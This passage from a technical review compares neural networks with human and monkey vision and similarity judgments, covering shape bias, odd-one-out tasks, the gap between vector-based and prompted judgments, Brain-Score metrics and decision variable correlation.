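The short list of answers is also easier to defend in a comparison with people than in a study of networks alone, because the participants had to choose from the same 16 categories. Letting the networks choose from 1,000 would have given them a different task. The full list is better for finding out what a network would answer without the experiment's restrictions.

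Several conclusions also hold with better images. On REFINED-BIAS, networks trained to ignore texture prefer shape more than ordinary ones do, and large models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2 clearly prefer shape. The BagNet finding that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on cue-conflict images.

There is much weaker evidence that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on texture whenever they classify a photograph. In most photographs, shape and texture indicate the same object, and a network's choice when they conflict may not show how much it uses each one when they match.

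Results from the original images also conflict on whether more shape bias makes a network more accurate on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy rose with texture bias among ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, but with shape bias among different architectures trained the same way. On REFINED-BIAS, networks with a stronger preference for shape were more accurate in both comparisons. But among the ResNet-50s, accuracy also rose with sensitivity to texture, so the more accurate networks were generally better at using both cues.

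## Similarity judgments computed from a model's vectors or asked of it in words

Researchers can find out which of three objects a model treats as the odd one out by calculating a choice from the model's activations or by asking the model in a prompt. An ordinary image classifier can't answer questions, so only the first method works for it. Outsiders can usually only prompt closed models. Both methods work on open language and vision-language models, and they can give different answers for the same model.

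To calculate a choice, researchers take each object's list of activations at some layer, which they call its vector, and compare the three possible pairs. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the inner product of the two vectors, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the remaining object is the odd one out.

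Researchers name or show the three objects in a prompt and ask the model which is the odd one out. Many studies use a variant that gives the model an anchor word and asks which of two other words is closer to it in meaning.

Both kinds of choice can be compared with a person's, but they use the model's activations differently. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest activations, and the model may never compute it. A prompted answer comes from the model's later layers, which can rely on some activations and ignore others. In the four-item example, items A, B and C have the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, 1). The cosine similarity of A and B is 0.98, so C is the odd one out. A readout that used only the second number would pair A with C and pick B as the odd one out.

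A prompted model may also fail for reasons unrelated to similarity, such as misinterpreting the question, favoring the first option or answering in the wrong format. A choice computed from vectors can depend on the layer they come from and on the text in which a word appears.

### Choices computed from vision networks

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared odd-one-out choices computed for a wide range of vision networks with an early release of the THINGS judgments. The human ceiling for these data was about 67%.

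A network's accuracy on ImageNet was only weakly correlated (0.10) with how often it agreed with people about the odd one out. Size and architecture made essentially no difference, but ResNet-50s trained with different objectives agreed with people to quite different degrees. Among self-supervised networks, those that learned both to match altered copies of a photograph and to separate different photographs agreed with people more often, even though some of the others were better classifiers.

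The training data mattered too, although this was clearest after the researchers had adjusted the vectors. They multiplied every vector by a single matrix W, which they chose to make people's choices as probable as possible. If S is the table of inner products between the transformed vectors, the probability that objects a and b are the closest pair among i, j and k is

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

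This raised agreement substantially, including on objects left out of the fitting and on two other data sets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. Image-text models and a vision transformer trained on a very large photo collection then did best, at 60% to 61.5%. Image-text models had been among the worst at judging vehicles before the adjustment, but afterward they and the large transformer were the best on almost every kind of object. Unlike retraining on human judgments, the adjustment doesn't change the network, so the information must already have been in the vectors but been given too little weight by cosine similarity.

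These networks are old now, and the finding about scale applies to this particular measure. Models trained on the study's largest image-text data set (6.6 billion images) and its smallest (400 million) scored about the same after the adjustment.

### The same choice for different reasons

Asked to pick the odd one out of a strawberry, a raspberry and a hammer, a person and a network might both pick the hammer, the person because the other two are fruit and the network because they are red. With a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, their choices might differ, with the person picking the fire engine and the network picking the banana.

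In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in the convolutional network VGG-16. They computed its choices for 20 million trios of photographs, then used the same method to derive 70 dimensions from these choices and 68 from the human judgments in THINGS.

Two raters sorted the dimensions into visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed and unclear, without knowing which came from the network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while most of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks also relied more on visual properties than people did, although the difference was smaller for CLIP.

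The similarity matrices of VGG-16 and people had a correlation of 0.55. Some dimensions matched better, with correlations up to 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. The network's closest counterpart to the human animal dimension had low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and mesh.

The researchers identified which dimension mattered most for a given choice by removing one dimension at a time from the fitted model and recalculating the probability of the choice. Across 10 million trios, the most important dimension was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. In a sizable share of cases, the network and people made the same choice based on very different dimensions.

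The dimensions summarize the choices, and removing one from the summary does not change the network or the person. The analysis therefore identifies the properties that best predict a choice, which may not be the ones that caused it. The labels also depend on the raters, who agreed about 82% of the time, but the same visual bias appeared in a separate check that used a language model's representations of text instead of raters.

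### Eight classes are enough to match similarity judgments

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs, using 2 to 64 broad categories instead of the usual 1,000. Of the networks compared, one trained to sort photographs into only eight categories matched human similarity judgments most closely.

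They got most of their classes from networks that other researchers had trained, such as CLIP. They found the principal components of such a network's activations across all the photographs. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes, splitting along the second as well gives four, and adding a third gives eight. CLIP's first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The new networks started from random weights and received only the class labels.

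To compare networks with people, Mehta and Bonner used the 1,854 object concepts in THINGS. They averaged each network's activations over all the photographs of a concept, about 14 per concept, and used RSA to compare these averages with the 66 dimensions derived from people's choices. They used 370 concepts to choose the best layer of each network and the other 1,484 to score that layer.

The network trained on eight classes from CLIP scored higher than every other type of model in the comparison, including two versions of CLIP, three generations of the self-supervised network DINO, and standard networks trained on 1,000 classes. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether its lead over these ready-made models was statistically significant. They did test for significance against a network with the same design and training photographs but the usual 1,000 labels, and the advantage held for most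 ways of defining the classes.

| Source of the classes | When the network beat 1,000-class training |
|---|---|
| CLIP, AlexNet or a supervised vision transformer | At every number of classes from 2 to 64 |
| DINOv3 | From 8 classes |
| WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns | From 10 classes |
| Three distinctions chosen by the researchers | With 8 classes, the only number tested |

A label with eight possible values contains at most three bits of information, but CLIP had to learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before these labels could be derived from it. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the labels depend on this knowledge. They made the handcrafted classes in the last row without CLIP, dividing the categories by whether objects are natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. The resulting network did slightly worse than the one trained on classes from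 CLIP but better than the one trained on 1,000 classes.

The advantage also appeared in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and a vision transformer. Even when trained on only 10,000 photographs, the coarse networks scored higher than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million. Networks trained on as few as eight classes also did as well as or better than 1,000-class networks at matching activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques. Classes based on raw pixel values produced poor matches there, so having few classes isn't enough by itself.

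The eight-class network has a more human-like similarity structure than CLIP, but it can assign only eight labels. A wolf and a husky will usually belong to the same class, so the network isn't trained to tell them apart. Mehta and Bonner write that human vision supports recognition across many more categories, which "clearly requires learning beyond what a handful of superordinate distinctions can provide." They suggest training a network on the broad classes first and finer ones later.

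They did not compare the networks' errors with people's. The only classification result they report for the coarse networks is accuracy on the networks' own classes, which they used to check that training had worked. We therefore don't know whether such a network would misclassify the same photographs as people. We also don't know how well it could tell wolves from huskies with a new readout, because its activations may contain finer distinctions than its training required.

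The scoring method makes this dissociation less surprising. The 1,484 concepts form about 1.1 million pairs, most of which combine different kinds of things, such as an animal and a tool. A network can rank most pairs roughly correctly by separating the broad kinds, even if it represents the similarities among animals poorly. The study reports an advantage within each of ten groups, such as animals, food and vehicles, but the score for an animal still includes its distances to all the tools and vehicles, so this doesn't test distinctions among animals. Averaging over the photographs of each concept also removes the differences between individual images, which determine where errors occur.

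### Language models that answer worse than their vectors suggest

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested the same language models both ways, computing similarity judgments from their vectors and asking for them in words. Each of the 2,539 items has an anchor word and two options, and at least 17 people had judged which option was closer in meaning to the anchor. A model's score is the share of items on which it agrees with most people, so guessing would give 50%. The average person scores 82%.

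For the vectors, the researchers reported the highest-scoring layer. The table shows some of the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow instructions. A number followed by "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Computed from vectors | Asked in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 79% | 70% |
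| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma2-2B | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 77% | 78% |

The scores from vectors differ by at most five points and do not vary consistently with model size. The prompted scores range from 44% to 83% and rise with size in every family with more than one model. The smallest Qwen and Llama models did no better than guessing, even though at least 96% of their answers were in a valid format. OpenELM models almost never gave a valid answer, but their vectors matched the majority on 77% to 81% of the items.

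The paper's title comes from an item in which people chose whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat". Most chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in the vectors of every model without instruction tuning. Neither answer is wrong, since the question doesn't specify what kind of closeness counts.

Size seems to matter less when more models are compared. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open language models 35,000 questions of this type about 128 objects from THINGS. They used each model's answers to estimate how similar the objects are to one another, then compared these estimates with people's judgments. They call the agreement representational alignment, although they measured it entirely from answers. Larger models agreed better with people, with a correlation of 0.45,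 but size had no significant effect of its own after accounting for instruction tuning, the width of the layers and other features. Several open models with much lower scores on a standard reasoning benchmark agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 did.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of agreement in that study. Tuning may give models a more human-like sense of similarity or only make them better at answering questions. The vectors Linhardt and colleagues examined suggest it can do more than improve answers. Tuning raised the vector-based score of the smallest Qwen model from 66% to 80%, but that of Llama-3.1-8B only from 81% to 82%.

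Two scores can also be equal without the vectors and the answers agreeing on the same items. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the vectors and answers of eight language models directly, without human data. In one task, the model had to choose which two of 16 nouns were most closely related to a given noun. In another, it had to name five words associated with the noun. The researchers repeated this for 5,000 nouns and calculated how similar each pair of nouns was, once from the answers and once from the vectors.

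Similarities computed from a model's vectors had a correlation of 0.43 with those from its choices and 0.18 with those from its free associations, averaged over models, layers and ways of obtaining the vectors. A model's vectors resembled other models' vectors much more than they resembled its own answers, with a correlation of 0.74 with the average of the other models' vectors. Part of the gap is probably measurement error, because a choice of two words out of 16 gives little information about exact distances, and free associations rarely overlap between nouns. The correlation for choices was higher when the vectors came from the wording of the task (0.46) than when they were averages over 50 ordinary sentences (0.35).

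A model's prompted judgments can also depend on how the objects are presented. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate the similarity of pairs from 0 to 100, then applied representational similarity analysis to the ratings. They call this a Turing experiment because the model takes the place of human participants. For 67 object names, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.74 with those of eight people. The researchers then asked GPT-4o about 55 objects in three different ways and compared its answers from each with a model of people's choices between pictures.

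| What GPT-4o rated | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.61 |
| Its own descriptions of the photographs | 0.65 |
| The objects' names | 0.69 |

GPT-4o best matched people's judgments of pictures when it saw no pictures. The researchers ran the word test 24 times, each time giving GPT-4o a different name and title, such as "Ms. Olson". These simulated participants agreed with each other far more than real people did, so a high correlation with the human average doesn't mean that a model reproduces the range of human opinion.

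The same ratings can look more or less human-like depending on the analysis. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of sentences correlated fairly strongly with people's, but the similarity structure of those ratings correlated substantially less.

### Visual information that doesn't reach the answer

Vision-language models have the same problem with pictures. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave open models six tasks that depend on seeing rather than on general knowledge, such as judging depth or deciding which of four labeled points corresponds to a reference point. They also took answers directly from each model's visual encoder, the part that turns the picture into vectors for the language model. The encoders did far better than the complete models, which often performed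 close to chance.

The researchers considered three explanations: the visual information might be lost on its way through the language model, the prompt might be badly worded, or the language model might use the information poorly. A simple readout at each layer of the language model was about as accurate as one from the encoder, which suggests that the information was not lost. Optimizing the prompt helped only a little. Further training of the language model improved the answers more than further training of the encoder or of the connection between them, which supports the third explanation. Before this training, the answers partly followed the pattern a model would produce without seeing the picture.

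This may be relevant to the seven open vision-language models that did no better than guessing by position when asked for the odd object in the Gestalt battery. Choices computed from their vectors might be more human-like, but nobody can tell from the answers alone.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many of a model's wrong answers occur even though its vectors contain the right one. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they took its vectors for the part of the picture showing the object and used the model's own output stage to convert each vector into a ranking of words. They then measured whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. A simple classifier combined the results from all layers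 to decide whether evidence for the right answer was present.

By this estimate, the evidence was present in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's. The classifier can be wrong, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound:

share of errors with the evidence present ≥ 1 − m / m₋

Here m is the share of errors in which the classifier finds no evidence, and m₋ is the same share after the object is blurred or partly covered. Suppose the classifier finds nothing in 30% of the errors, and in 75% of them after blurring. The researchers assume that it finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when it is blurred. If the evidence were absent in more than 40% of the errors, the classifier would find nothing in more than 0.75 × 40% = 30% of them, which exceeds the observed share, so the evidence must be present in at least 60%. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA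 and 61% for Qwen.

The classifier had an advantage over the models because the researchers told it where the object was. Some of the "unused" evidence may therefore belong to objects the model failed to find. Increasing the model's attention to the right part of the picture corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had detected the evidence as when it had not.

Names may explain part of the gap. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), vision-language models do much better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when their vectors contain enough information about both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes removed much of the difference. If a model compares objects mainly by name, it makes sense that GPT-4o's ratings became more human-like when it worked from descriptions.

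### Do the vectors set an upper limit?

Linhardt and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may agree with human judgments at most about as well as its vectors do. Their data mostly fit this. Of the 11 instruction-tuned models that usually gave valid answers, seven scored lower when prompted than when their vectors were used, and two scored the same. Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini scored one point higher when prompted, but with 2,539 items, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favors the vectors, because the researchers picked each model's best layer using the same items on which they scored it.

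But the suggestion doesn't hold as a general rule. Cosine similarity is only one way of using a vector, and a model's later layers can use the vector differently. In the four-item example, if people judged by the second number, cosine similarity would give the wrong odd one out, while a readout of the second number would give the right one. Muttenthaler and colleagues saw this effect in real data when they fitted a matrix to vision networks and got more agreement with people from the vectors than cosine similarity had shown. A prompt can also provide context that a word lacks by itself. The vector for "bat" may be closer to "ball" than to "owl", but a question about animals should change that.

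In vision-language models, the language model can improve on the vectors it receives. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about which parts of a picture belong together builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) made the vectors for different parts of a picture less informative by restricting how much they could influence each other, and the language model largely made up for the loss.

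If the encoder produces the same vectors for two photographs, later parts of the model can't distinguish them. But an odd-one-out score based on cosine similarity doesn't measure how much information the vectors contain, so a low score doesn't rule out human-like answers. A high score doesn't guarantee them either, since the smallest Qwen and Llama models have high scores but don't give human-like answers.

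## Whether different measures rank the same models as human-like

CORnet-S matched recordings from monkeys' brains well but made much the same errors as an ordinary network. It could be an exception, or scores for matching brains and scores for matching behavior could be only weakly related in general. Researchers can test this by applying many measures to the same models and comparing the rankings.

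Brain-Score, the benchmark that CORnet-S's designers used, scores the same models on many measures, so the resulting rankings can be compared. Its neural measures compare a model's activations with recordings from four visual areas of monkeys' brains: V1 and V2 (early), V4, and inferotemporal cortex (late). Its behavioral measures compare the model's answers with those of people or monkeys. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024), Ahlert, Klein and colleagues took the 80 models that had scores on all 69 measures they considered and calculated the rank correlation between every two measures. The average was 0.198. Two rankings with that correlation typically put about 57% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

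In the benchmark as it stood in 2024, behavioral measures correlated strongly with each other, especially those based on the model-vs-human images. Measures of the same brain area also tended to agree, but correlations between neural and behavioral scores were low and sometimes negative.

Ahlert and colleagues also included the odd-one-out scores that Muttenthaler and colleagues had computed from networks' activations. These correlated more with scores for V1, which mainly responds to simple features such as edges, than with the other behavioral scores. This is surprising because people's odd-one-out choices depend mostly on what the objects are. But the evidence is weak, since only 42 models had all the necessary scores, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and 25 of the 42 models were variants of three convolutional designs.

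### How averaging let behavior dominate

A model's total on Brain-Score was the average of its neural and behavioral scores. Equal weighting did not give the two scores equal influence on the ranking, because a score that hardly varies between models can't change their order much.

| Model | Neural | Behavioral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Q | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.435 |
| R | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.495 |

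P has the best neural score but ranks last. The behavioral scores are five times as spread out as the neural ones, so they alone determine the ranking.

Something similar happened on the real benchmark. Behavioral scores explained 95.25% of the variance in the total, and neural scores explained 33.33%. These add up to more than 100% because the two sets of scores are correlated. If the figures are squared correlations, as "variance explained" usually means, the behavioral scores were nearly four times as spread out as the neural ones. The two models with the best totals ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

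Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the scores. The first rescales every measure to have the same spread before averaging. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original, and behavioral scores still dominated it, because a few models with extreme neural scores accounted for much of the neural spread. The second averages each model's ranks instead of its scores, and its ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the original. They describe the changes as not "dramatic", but at that correlation about a third of model pairs would change order. The choice of averaging method could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about which kind of training makes models more human-like.

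### Comparing models with each other

Two other studies found much closer links between representations and behavior. Bo and colleagues compared 19 vision models with each other, not with people or brains. For each of 20 image sets, they measured how similar the activations were in each of the 171 pairs of models and how similarly the two models classified the images, then correlated the two sets of scores. Seventeen sets contained altered images of the kind used in the model-vs-human benchmark. In the other three, the models classified textures, flowers or faces.

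| Measure of representational similarity | Correlation with behavioral similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of one system's activations that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. It ignores how large the activations are, so rescaling the four items in the earlier example from (10, 1) to (1, 10) would leave the score at its maximum. Linear predictivity is nearly as flexible. The three measures at the top of the table, by contrast, depend on the overall geometry.

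Bo and colleagues conclude that researchers who care about function should prefer measures like these three. They don't expect even these to match behavior perfectly.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table may be less informative about ordinary models than it seems, because the 19 models included untrained networks with random weights. An untrained network differs from a trained one in both its activations and its answers, so any measure that separates the two will correlate with behavior. The researchers measured this separation with d′, the difference between the average similarity of two trained networks and that of a trained and an untrained one, divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 3.73 for Procrustes distance, 0.55 for linear predictivity, and at least 1.68 for behavioral measures.

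A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half the pairs consist of two trained networks and half of a trained and an untrained one, and that within each half, representational and behavioral similarity are completely unrelated. If the two measures have d′ values of *a* and *b*, their correlation across all pairs will still be

r = ab / √((4 + a²)(4 + b²))

With *b* = 1.68, this gives 0.57 for Procrustes distance and 0.17 for linear predictivity. The true mix of pairs was different, but these values are not far below the reported 0.70 and 0.30. Much of the advantage of Procrustes distance could therefore come from distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones, which isn't necessary when choosing between two trained models.

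The second study doesn't have this problem because all of its networks were trained. Xu and colleagues introduced misclassification agreement and class-level error similarity, and checked how these two measures and error consistency relate to CKA. They used 14 sets of altered images, one set of unusually difficult photographs, and two sets of videos of people cooking or doing other things in a kitchen. The table summarizes the rank correlations with CKA across the 17 sets.

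| Behavioral measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Misclassification agreement | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Class-level error similarity | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The two lowest values, both 0.08, have plausible explanations. The one for misclassification agreement comes from a set on which the networks were about 98% accurate, so pairs of networks shared very few errors. The one for class-level similarity comes from one of the video sets, and Xu and colleagues attribute it to an extreme imbalance between the categories.

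Networks with similar activations tend to fail on the same images, even among trained networks. This may be partly because two networks of the same type usually have similar accuracies as well as similar activations, and similar accuracies allow a higher κ.

Pooling different kinds of images can reverse the correlation between two measures. Error consistency and misclassification agreement were positively correlated within each of the 17 image sets, but the correlation was −0.23 across the 14 sets of altered images combined and −0.29 across the other three combined. Heavy distortion tends to go with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement, and in the pooled data this pattern outweighs the differences between networks.

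### Why both results can be true

The average correlation of 0.2 on Brain-Score is compatible with the correlations of 0.7 in the other two studies because the data points differ. Each data point on Brain-Score is one model's similarity to people or monkeys, while each data point in the other two studies is the similarity between two models.

If models were points on a circle with a person at the center, some would be next to each other and others on opposite sides. The distances between models would vary a lot, so two reasonable ways of measuring them would mostly agree. But every model would be equally far from the person, so small measurement errors would decide how the models ranked by that distance, and two measures might produce unrelated rankings. Real models don't lie on a perfect circle. Still, if they differ from people by similar amounts and in various directions, we should expect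 measures to correlate strongly on the distances between models and weakly on rankings of human-likeness.

Noise makes this worse. A network usually gives exactly the same activations and answers every time it sees an image, whereas neurons fire irregularly and people press the wrong key. Noise of this kind lowers a correlation roughly as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

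A measure's reliability is the correlation expected between its scores for a group of models and the scores from a repeat of the experiment. If two measures each had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2. The wide intervals that Klein and colleagues estimated for the leading models on Brain-Score suggest that low reliability is a real concern. Ahlert and colleagues interpret the low correlations as a sign that human-likeness has several dimensions, provided the measures are sound. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The behavioral measures agree well with each other, so they can't all be very noisy, and noise alone wouldn't produce consistently negative correlations.

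The choice of readout matters too. Bo and colleagues took each model's activations from the last layer before the output and trained a new linear readout on them for every set of images. Their measure of behavior was therefore a simple function of the same activations they used to measure representational similarity, which makes the two measures more likely to be closely related. A model's Brain-Score, by contrast, may combine neural scores from several intermediate layers with answers from the end of the network. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different readout, such as one that uses only a few units, could change their results.

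The main neural measures on Brain-Score use linear predictivity, which had one of the weakest relationships with behavior even between models. A low correlation with behavior on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that a geometric measure would do equally badly, though the correlations between models do not show that it would do better. Xu and colleagues point out that their results come only from pairs of models, and that someone would have to repeat the comparison with people before using shared errors as a substitute for brain data.

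### Decision variable correlation

Qian and colleagues developed decision variable correlation (DVC), a measure that uses only the information in a representation that is relevant to a particular decision. They took the idea from signal detection theory, in which an observer choosing between two answers first reduces the evidence to a single number, the decision variable, and then compares it with a threshold. DVC measures how well two observers' decision variables match, image by image. These variables can differ greatly even when the observers are equally accurate.

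The researchers applied it to recordings from two macaques that had seen 3,200 computer-generated images of objects on natural backgrounds. There were eight categories, including cars, boats, faces and fruit, with 400 images in each. Each monkey contributed 100 neurons from V4 and inferotemporal cortex. The method works like this:

1. Reduce each system's activations to 25 principal components, so that a network with millions of activations has no advantage over 100 neurons.
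2. Choose two categories, such as cars and boats, and find the direction in each system's activations that best separates them.
3. Project every image onto that direction. The result is one number that represents how car-like or boat-like the image is for that system.
4. Correlate the two systems' numbers across the cars, then separately across the boats.
5. Correct for noise, and average the results over all 28 pairs of categories.

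The fourth step calculates the correlation separately for each category because any two competent systems will place cars on one side and boats on the other, which alone would produce a high correlation if the categories were pooled. Among cars, the correlation is high only if the cars most boat-like for one system are also the most boat-like for the other.

To correct for noise, the researchers split each system's neurons or units into two halves and calculated the decision variable from each half. Call the halves A₁ and A₂ for one system and B₁ and B₂ for the other. If *r*(cross) is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of A and a half of B, then

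DVC = r(cross) / √(r(A₁, A₂) × r(B₁, B₂))

For example, suppose the two halves of one monkey's neurons correlate at 0.64, the two halves of the other monkey's neurons at 0.81, and halves from different monkeys at 0.36. The denominator is 0.72, so the corrected correlation is 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5. The correction assumes that the noise in the two halves is independent.

| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
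| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 models trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 adversarially trained models | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 models trained on larger data sets | 0.24 |

The models matched the monkeys about half as well as the monkeys matched each other. Among the 43 ImageNet models, accuracy on ImageNet correlated at −0.70 with the match to monkeys, so better classifiers tended to match the monkeys less well. The result held when the researchers kept 10 or 50 principal components instead of 25. In a second data set, with 168 neurons from one monkey that saw natural images, the correlation was −0.84.

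They also calculated κ on the main data set, using trained classifiers to turn both the models' activations and the monkeys' neural activity into answers. The average κ was 0.13 between models and monkeys, 0.23 between models, and 0.22 between the two monkeys. With an equally good readout for every system, the networks agreed with each other about as much as the monkeys did, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that networks agreed with each other far more than people did. The readout may not explain all of the difference, because the two studies also used different species and images.

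The measure's name can mislead, because the monkeys only looked at the images and made no decisions. The decision variable is what an ideal linear readout could extract from their neurons. A monkey's brain may not use that readout, or may not combine the neurons' activity linearly at all. Qian and colleagues therefore describe DVC as a measure of representational similarity. They also warn against generalizing to people, because the objects in the images may matter less to monkeys than to us.

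Another reason for caution is that some of the 0.29 DVC between models and monkeys may reflect simple properties of the images, such as where the object's outline falls, instead of anything specific to object recognition. Even the raw pixels had a DVC of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other. A linear classifier using only pixels separated pairs of categories with about 70% accuracy, and the pattern it used to tell chairs from cars showed outlines of both.

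The adversarially trained models had an average DVC of 0.69 with each other, despite having different architectures, but only 0.27 with the monkeys. They had converged on a solution that monkeys don't share. If models differed from brains only because of random imperfections, they should differ from each other in the same haphazard way. The result fits the argument in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) that systems come to resemble each other to the extent that they develop under the same constraints, such as their senses, goals and experience. (A species' *Umwelt* is the world as it perceives it.) Bosch and colleagues contrast this with the view that all capable systems approach a single best representation of the world, in which case the remaining differences should be mostly noise.

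### What happens as models improve

The negative correlation with ImageNet accuracy conflicts with other results. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a positive correlation of 0.53 between vision models' ImageNet accuracy and their similarity to the brain, and similar values for two harder versions of ImageNet. Both findings come from comparing ready-made models, which differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how accuracy itself affects either correlation.

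Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided much of this problem by training over 600 models themselves. They varied the architecture, the number of weights and the number of training images, which ranged from one per category to the whole of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection whose categories better reflect what people encounter. They then scored the models on neural and behavioral measures from Brain-Score. If *C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves that best fit the scores were

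behavioral score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

The behavioral and neural scores both have a maximum of 1. According to these curves, the behavioral score approaches 1 with enough computation, while the neural score levels off at 0.48. Self-supervised networks showed the same pattern. Scale helped least for V1, more for each successive visual area, and most for behavior.

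The behavioral score approaches a perfect 1 extremely slowly, however, since halving the remaining distance takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation. The perfect score is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the models in the study, and Gokce and Schrimpf caution that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested. The leveling off of the neural score is better supported, because halving the distance to its limit takes only about 76 times as much computation, and many of the larger models were already close to that limit.

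The choice of behavioral score also limits the conclusion. The researchers trained a classifier on each model's activations using 2,160 labeled images, then compared its pattern of confusions on 240 other images with that of primates. This score closely tracked the model's accuracy. It can keep rising as models improve, whereas κ must fall once a model becomes much more accurate than people. A model that scores near the top could still make errors unlike ours on the distorted images in the model-vs-human benchmark. The result also doesn't extend to similarity judgments, where Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no benefit from larger models.

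The range of models tested helps reconcile the neural results, which showed a plateau in one study and a decline in the other. The choice of monkeys can't explain this difference for V4 and inferotemporal cortex, because Gokce and Schrimpf used recordings from the same experiment as Qian and colleagues did for their main result. But Gokce and Schrimpf included many very poor models, trained on a handful of images per category, and going from a poor model to a decent one raises the neural score considerably. Qian and colleagues' 43 models were all at least decent, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 85%, so their results don't include that early improvement.

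The measures also differ. A model scores well on linear predictivity if it contains the features needed to predict the neurons, and a better classifier can add new features without losing these. DVC depends on the features that best separate the categories, and in a better classifier these may be features that monkeys don't use. A model could therefore predict neurons as well as before while its evidence for each decision became less monkey-like. This explanation is plausible but untested. In Qian and colleagues' data, RSA between category averages also declined as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.66, so the decline isn't limited to DVC.

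### Ties at the top

Rankings also separate the best models poorly. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video model, had the highest overall scores by both RSA and linear predictivity. But two versions of CLIP and a model trained to reconstruct scenes in 3D did nearly as well, although CLIP and the reconstruction model have little in common with V-JEPA 2 or with each other.

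The researchers repeatedly resampled the ten participants to calculate a 95% interval for the best model's average score. They counted any model whose own average fell within that interval as tied with the best, and most brain regions had several such models. This rule probably exaggerates the number of ties, because a participant with noisy data lowers every model's score, which widens the interval without changing the models' order.

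When scored by linear predictivity, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region, but they did not reach that level when scored by RSA. Whether a model has reached the human ceiling for brain activity may therefore depend on the measure, even with the same model, people and videos.

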